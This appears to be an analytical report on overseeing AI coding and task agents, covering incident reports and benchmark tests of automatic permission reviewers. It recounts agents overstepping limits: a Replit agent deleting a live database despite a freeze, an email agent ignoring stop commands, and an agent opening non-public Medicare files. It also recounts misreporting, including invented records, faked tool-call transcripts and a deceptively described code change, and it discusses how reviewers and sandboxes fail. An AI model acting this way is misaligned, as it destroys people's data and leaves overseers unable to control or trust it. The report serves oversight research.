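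Even a perfect predictor would copy its user's mistakes, such as sharing data in the false belief that the task needs it. It could also treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly only because they are tired or in a hurry, and recommends that software not treat repeated approval as consent to future requests. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants made 20 decisions after answering questions about privacy, so they probably decided more deliberately than someone handling their 200th request of a working day.

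### What security leaders claim to see

Companies also need to review agents that their employees run. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The two answers are compatible, because a company can see which systems an agent connects to without recording everything it does there, though Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* presents the difference as a gap between confidence and knowledge.

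Illumio probably sponsored the survey, since it is the only company the article quotes, but the article doesn't name a sponsor. Illumio sells software that gives companies a view of their networks and contains intruders, as Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era* describes, so it benefits when security leaders worry about what they can't see. The 49% could nonetheless be too high, because nobody tested whether these organisations could reconstruct an agent's actions, and respondents who have never had to try may not know what the logs leave out.

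The wording of such questions makes a large difference. *Rubrik survey warns of AI agents outpacing security* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes another survey, of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which only 23% reported full visibility. That survey came from Rubrik, which also sells security products. The 84%, 49% and 23% results don't necessarily contradict each other, since "visibility", "every action" and "full visibility" are different standards.

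Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* reports that 68% of survey respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of respondents were therefore highly confident despite having made such a discovery. Finding these agents may even have made some of them confident, since an organisation with poor monitoring would find fewer.

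In the same survey, the most common requirement when an agent exceeded its scope was human approval, at 38%, while 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Human approval helps only if software first detects that the agent has exceeded its scope, and an agent nobody knows about is unlikely to be connected to that software.

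## Incident reports: what reviewers could see, and when

Some organisations learn what their agents can do only after an agent has caused damage. Reports of these incidents describe real permissions and losses, and readers can often use them to work out what the person in charge saw at the time. However, many reports rely on one side's account, and the press mostly covers the spectacular cases.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

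In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that show the agent acknowledging a further instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted the company's live database.

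The agent must have had access that let it delete live data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. None of these reports mentions a permission prompt for the deletion, so clearer wording on a prompt would not have helped. A "never" rule for the live database would have helped if the platform had enforced it outside the model.

A better display could have helped afterwards. The agent told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack found that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint also reverses changes to the database. A list of checkpoints beside the conversation would have immediately shown Lemkin that the agent was wrong.

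Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that 1,206 records of executives were lost and that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, so its motive is hard to establish. Invented records make a deletion harder to notice for anyone who only checks that the database contains data.

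According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Replit's response included separating databases and making rollback safer. If an agent works on a separate copy, the live data survives even when nobody notices its mistake in time.

### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could see an AI agent deleting her emails as it happened. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to check her main inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, although Goldman (2026) writes that it deleted the entire inbox.

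Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer. She had the information a reviewer needs, because she knew what the agent was doing and that she hadn't authorised it, but she had no stop button that worked without the model following her instruction.

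Yue suspected that her instruction had disappeared during context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses the earlier part of a long session. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

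If Yue is right about compaction, her precautions could not have revealed the problem. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, which probably never filled the model's memory. An interface could show which of the user's instructions remain after each compaction, but that would help only if the user was watching. Restricting the agent's access would have been more reliable. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to delete anything.

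### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which reportedly chose to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

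Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", according to The Stack.

The two accounts are compatible on permissions. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the newspaper's account is correct, the agent chose deletion as the solution, and an engineer might have chosen a different one.

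It isn't clear what the engineer saw. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an Amazon spokesperson told reporters that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. One of the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent solve the problem without intervening. The engineers may have switched the prompts off, or someone may have approved the deletion without understanding it. A clearer prompt could have helped only in the second case.

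In either case, a display of effective permissions, like Salmon's for Windows files, might have shown the engineer beforehand that the agent could do more than expected. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review after the incidents, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

### Medicare files that nobody noticed for weeks

Lemkin and Yue found out quickly because they were the ones losing data. It took much longer when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June 2026. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in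 parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

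The agent had permission to do research but not to open these files, so a list of its permissions would not have revealed the problem. The portal's operators didn't notice the breach either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

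OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but they were among the "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it later reviewed. One person reading nonstop at 20 seconds per run would need more than 600 years to read a billion of them. Software therefore has to choose which runs a person sees, and a better display of a single run would not have changed that.

After finding the incident, OpenAI waited another 29 days before reporting it to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email described what the agent had accessed and offered evidence, so an unclear record did not cause the delay. In November, a government review recommended mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

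OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The strength of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's records were. The portal's own logs could provide an independent check, since logs can include events that never set off an alarm.

### An audit with more text than people could read

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated another incident at OpenAI in much more detail. In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

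OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the minimal permissions they needed to install software packages also let them write to the board. A reviewer who saw "may install packages" in a list of permissions would have been unlikely to realise that agents could use it to organise a joint project.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

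The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, some of which were already in the first set. METR then substantially revised its report.

Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

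Their judgment was also unreliable. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised the transcript did not make the deception clear. METR had a second agent check the summary, and that agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. A reviewer who relied on either agent could have missed that nobody with authority over the code had agreed to the change.

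GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the reading, had also taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that agents had successfully altered other records. A recorder outside the agent's control, as in AgentSpy, would make such forgery much harder.

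METR did not investigate when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that US Senator Josh Hawley wants OpenAI to say when it learned. He also objects that the investigators could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI redacted details about it. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

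### Three actions stopped in advance

Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that its automatic reviewer stopped inside the company. In the billing case mentioned earlier, a reviewer could detect the mismatch by comparing the request for read-only access with the role Claude chose, which gave control of the whole cloud account. The reviewer didn't have to predict how anyone would use the access. But a prompt might have hidden the problem if it showed only the role's name and not what the role allows.

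In the second case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. As with a push to a public repository, the action was dangerous because of where the report would go. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes on roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Even a short command can have effects this large, so a prompt should show how many things the command would affect.

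Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product. It doesn't say how many harmful actions the automatic reviewer missed inside the company over the same period, or how many harmless ones it blocked.

### Display, enforcement and scope

Several cases involved more than one kind of failure:

| Case | Display | Enforcement | Breadth of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Rollback was not obvious after the deletion | Nothing enforced the freeze | Agent could delete live data |
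| Email | Yue saw the deletions | Nothing enforced her instruction or her commands to stop | Agent could delete, though the task was to suggest |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Broader than expected |
| Medicare | No alert at the time | Agent bypassed restrictions | Did not include the files |
| Hugging Face | Records too long for people to read | Isolation failed | Package access also allowed messaging |

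Better displays might have limited the damage in some of these cases, but the most obvious remedies for Replit and the email agent are narrower access and enforced limits. Displays matter more when a person still has to decide something, as with the billing role.

Huang sees a different problem in the first three cases. People approve individual operations, but the harm lies in the outcome, which a record of 47 approvals may not show. This criticism holds when permitted steps together cause a leak. It is less convincing for Replit and the email agent, where the deletion itself was the harm and blocking that one operation would have prevented it. Huang's other criticism, that neither interface made the user's restriction persist, fits these two cases better.

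We can learn little from failures like these about how often review works. Suppose five harmful actions get past reviewers and make the news. The reviewers stopped five others if they catch half of all harmful actions, and 495 if they catch 99%. The news would look the same in both cases, because a refused deletion usually leaves only a line in a log. Counting refusals would not be enough either, since many of them stop something harmless. Someone would have to judge what each refused request would have done.

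## Tests of automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer's errors are easier to measure than a person's, because researchers can run the software on thousands of actions that someone has already labelled. But the results depend heavily on which actions they choose. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in one of Anthropic's tests and 81% in a test by outside researchers.

### How auto mode divides the work

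According to Anthropic's description from March 2026, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Calls that can't change anything, such as searching files, run at once, and so do calls that match the user's narrower "allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later in Git.
3. A language model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model judges the same call again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer counts.
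4. When the model blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. It can try something else or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. If the agent is running unattended in a script, the program stops.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a web page could influence the model's decision. But without them, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the model can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

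In this design, the user gets a prompt when the agent is stuck, not when the model is unsure. If the model wrongly allows a dangerous call, the call runs without a prompt, and the user can discover it only afterwards.

### Error rates on different sets of actions

In Anthropic's March results, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The quick first answer alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 real actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

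Of these miss rates, the 17% is the most relevant to overreach, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. An automatic reviewer might miss more of those.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, later tested the model by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the model more information, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It doesn't report false-alarm rates before and after, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall.

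In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, but even without auto mode, fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded. Michael and Roesner note that automatic reviewers in general are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work on servers and software releases. In each one, the user's aim is clear, but the request doesn't specify exactly what the agent may change, how much that could affect, or how risky it is. In a similar example from Anthropic's own records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.

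Edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check, made up 36.8% of the agents' changes. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable. The model also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge, blocking 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Its d′ was about zero, so it apparently could not tell the two apart on these requests.

| Actions tested | Number | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
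|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls (Anthropic) | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | – |
| Invented data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Invented attacks (Apollo Research) | Not published | 12%, later 7% | Not published |
| Ambiguous requests, all changes (Ji and colleagues) | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, judged by the model (Ji and colleagues) | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

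Averaging these rates would be a mistake. If we pooled Anthropic's real cases with its invented leaks, the miss rate would be 6.3%, mainly because the 1,000 invented leaks would far outnumber the 52 real cases, which are harder to collect. Ji and colleagues describe the gap between their result and Anthropic's as a difference in workload, not a contradiction. A developer who gives precise instructions should expect rates closer to Anthropic's than one who writes "tidy up the server". The software has also changed since Ji and colleagues published their results in April.

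Auto mode is hard to test independently because Anthropic hasn't released the source code. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, could test it only inside Claude Code, by getting the agent to propose each call. The agent never proposed some of the calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores.

### Commands that look harmless

Like a person reading a prompt, an automatic reviewer may not be able to tell what a command does from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing files that a program can regenerate. A file in the project defines what the command deletes, which could be a temporary folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

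To test this, they hid harmful behaviour in the tools of 102 coding tasks and gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command. One automatic reviewer blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones. Auto mode left 62.7% of the dangerous tasks harmed, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the agent. (Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the judge, so this isn't the error rate of Anthropic's product.)

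Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with the network switched off. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model blocks the command. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only one of the 102 safe twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The report covers only one run and misses effects that occur only over a network. A human reviewer would probably also benefit from a report that "make clean" would delete the source folder.

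### Allowing what the user has permitted

A reviewer also has to let authorised actions through. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs, which places each of 50 operations in four situations, two with valid authorisation and two without. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A reviewer that blocks all refunds gets half of the refund cases wrong.

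Jing and colleagues tested eight set-ups, which did not include auto mode. Two judged all 160 test cases correctly, while another, a model trained to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

They also found that a block doesn't always reflect a judgment. When they asked one small model for a detailed, structured answer, it allowed no forbidden operations but only ten of the 80 authorised ones. Most of the blocks occurred because the software couldn't read the model's answer. Once the software forced the model to use the right format, the model allowed 71 authorised operations and still no forbidden ones, an improvement that a company counting only prevented harm would have missed.

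Adding a second automatic reviewer can also do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, the best model wrongly approved one. A second model with a veto corrected that error but rejected 171 authorised requests that the first had allowed. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may respond to such denials by switching the reviewer off or granting broader permissions.

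### The argument against constant human approval

The main argument for automatic review is that software doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode's catch rate stayed flat during long sessions while the testers' fell. Software can also gather more facts about each call than a person would. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode now checks the project for changes that Git hasn't saved.

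Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, similarly told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. According to Clubic, he also said in the interview that people at Amazon still make the decisions, but that it is unfair to make them decide over and over.

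Brandwine presents no measurements in these reports, and Amazon sells software that enforces rules on agents. His argument is a stronger case for asking people for fewer approvals than for having a model give those approvals instead. Amazon's approach includes fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower rules for each task. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent, because language models can't reliably enforce limits. It reserves human approval for serious decisions, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data.

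Amazon also introduced more reviews by senior engineers after incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This is consistent with Brandwine's position if the engineers see a few important changes rather than a constant stream.

### Hidden criteria and shared mistakes

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control. This objection applies less to auto mode than to the unannounced approvals they found in the Claude chatbot. Users can switch auto mode off, print its default rules, and edit its lists of trusted places, forbidden actions and exceptions, but they can't edit the fixed instructions for how the model interprets a command or recognises the user's consent.

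Those instructions matter because in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) had not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A user could therefore read every editable rule and still not foresee this kind of error.

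An automatic reviewer's mistakes may also cluster. If 1,000 developers each check a dangerous command, some will probably catch it, because people are careless at different moments. A model that treats "clean up" as consent may make the same mistake for all 1,000. The clustering isn't complete, because a model's judgments can also vary between runs. In Jing and colleagues' tests, one small model judged the same cases three times and allowed three forbidden operations, then none, then 14.

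People may also stop checking altogether. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports for Anthropic that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One engineer she interviewed usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. The product is meant to reduce interruptions, but this gives people fewer chances to notice what the automatic reviewer has missed.

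### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, so an automatic reviewer or a person has fewer decisions to make. In the default sandbox of OpenAI's Codex, for example, the automatic reviewer receives only requests to act outside the workspace.

The agent can still do damage inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harmful actions in their tests, such as deleting source files, would never reach Codex's reviewer. A sandbox therefore works best with a disposable copy of the project or a recent backup.

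Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic writes that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Someone has to decide which openings to allow, and agents can misuse them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through an opening meant for installing packages. But a team makes these decisions only occasionally and can discuss them, while a developer may face hundreds of permission prompts in a day.

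### Reviewing the automatic reviewer

People who hand routine approvals to software still have to audit its rules, samples of what it allowed and blocked, and the few decisions that still reach them. Vorwerck's interviews show how some companies adjust the rules. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous delete commands outright. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call himself when he works on production systems.

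A model may not apply rules as written, so reading them isn't enough. In one test, *Jev-Guard* (2026) split the category "credential access" into password files and access tokens, and the model then classified reading a password file as harmless. It got all four affected cases wrong but the other 20 right, so its overall score of 83% hid the failure. The effect of a rule can also change while its text stays the same. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested six edits that only changed how an organisation classified its data, and all six changed who could do what.

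Jing and colleagues suggest a more reliable check. Before changing a reviewer, a team lists forbidden operations that the reviewer must block and authorised ones that it must allow. After the change, the team tests the reviewer on every listed operation. Success on other requests can't make up for a failure on any of these.

Samples are harder to use than they seem. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are dangerous, and the automatic reviewer has the 83% catch rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's tests on real sessions:

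| | Dangerous calls | Acceptable calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |

At 20 seconds each, a person could read all 483 blocked calls in under three hours and learn a lot about false alarms. But only about one in 5,900 allowed calls is a miss, so a 95% chance of finding one would require reading about 17,500 randomly chosen allowed calls, which would take 97 hours. It makes more sense to concentrate on calls that delete something or send data outside, and to plant known bad calls.

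The number of blocks is weak evidence that a reviewer works, because it includes false alarms. Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would contain a block if each had 26 calls, all of them acceptable.

For decisions that still reach a person, AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened. If the person and the agent agree consistently over time, a company can move from approving actions in advance to reviewing them afterwards. The outcome is the most important thing to record, because high agreement may only mean that the person approves everything.

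There is little direct evidence on how well people do this kind of review. *Subjects, Not Authors* sends suspicious rule changes to a person but doesn't measure whether the person catches the bad ones. Studies in which people label test cases are the closest substitute. The three security experts who independently labelled AuthorizationPairs had the policy and all the evidence in front of them, and they agreed on 186 of 200 cases.

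Volunteers found a similar task harder. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) had three people judge whether 106 changes made by agents in simulated office tasks were authorised. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and 72 of those verdicts matched the answer key. In the other six, the majority accepted a change that the key classed as unauthorised. More than half of the changes on their short list were unauthorised, so someone searching thousands of allowed calls for one that should have been blocked would probably do worse.
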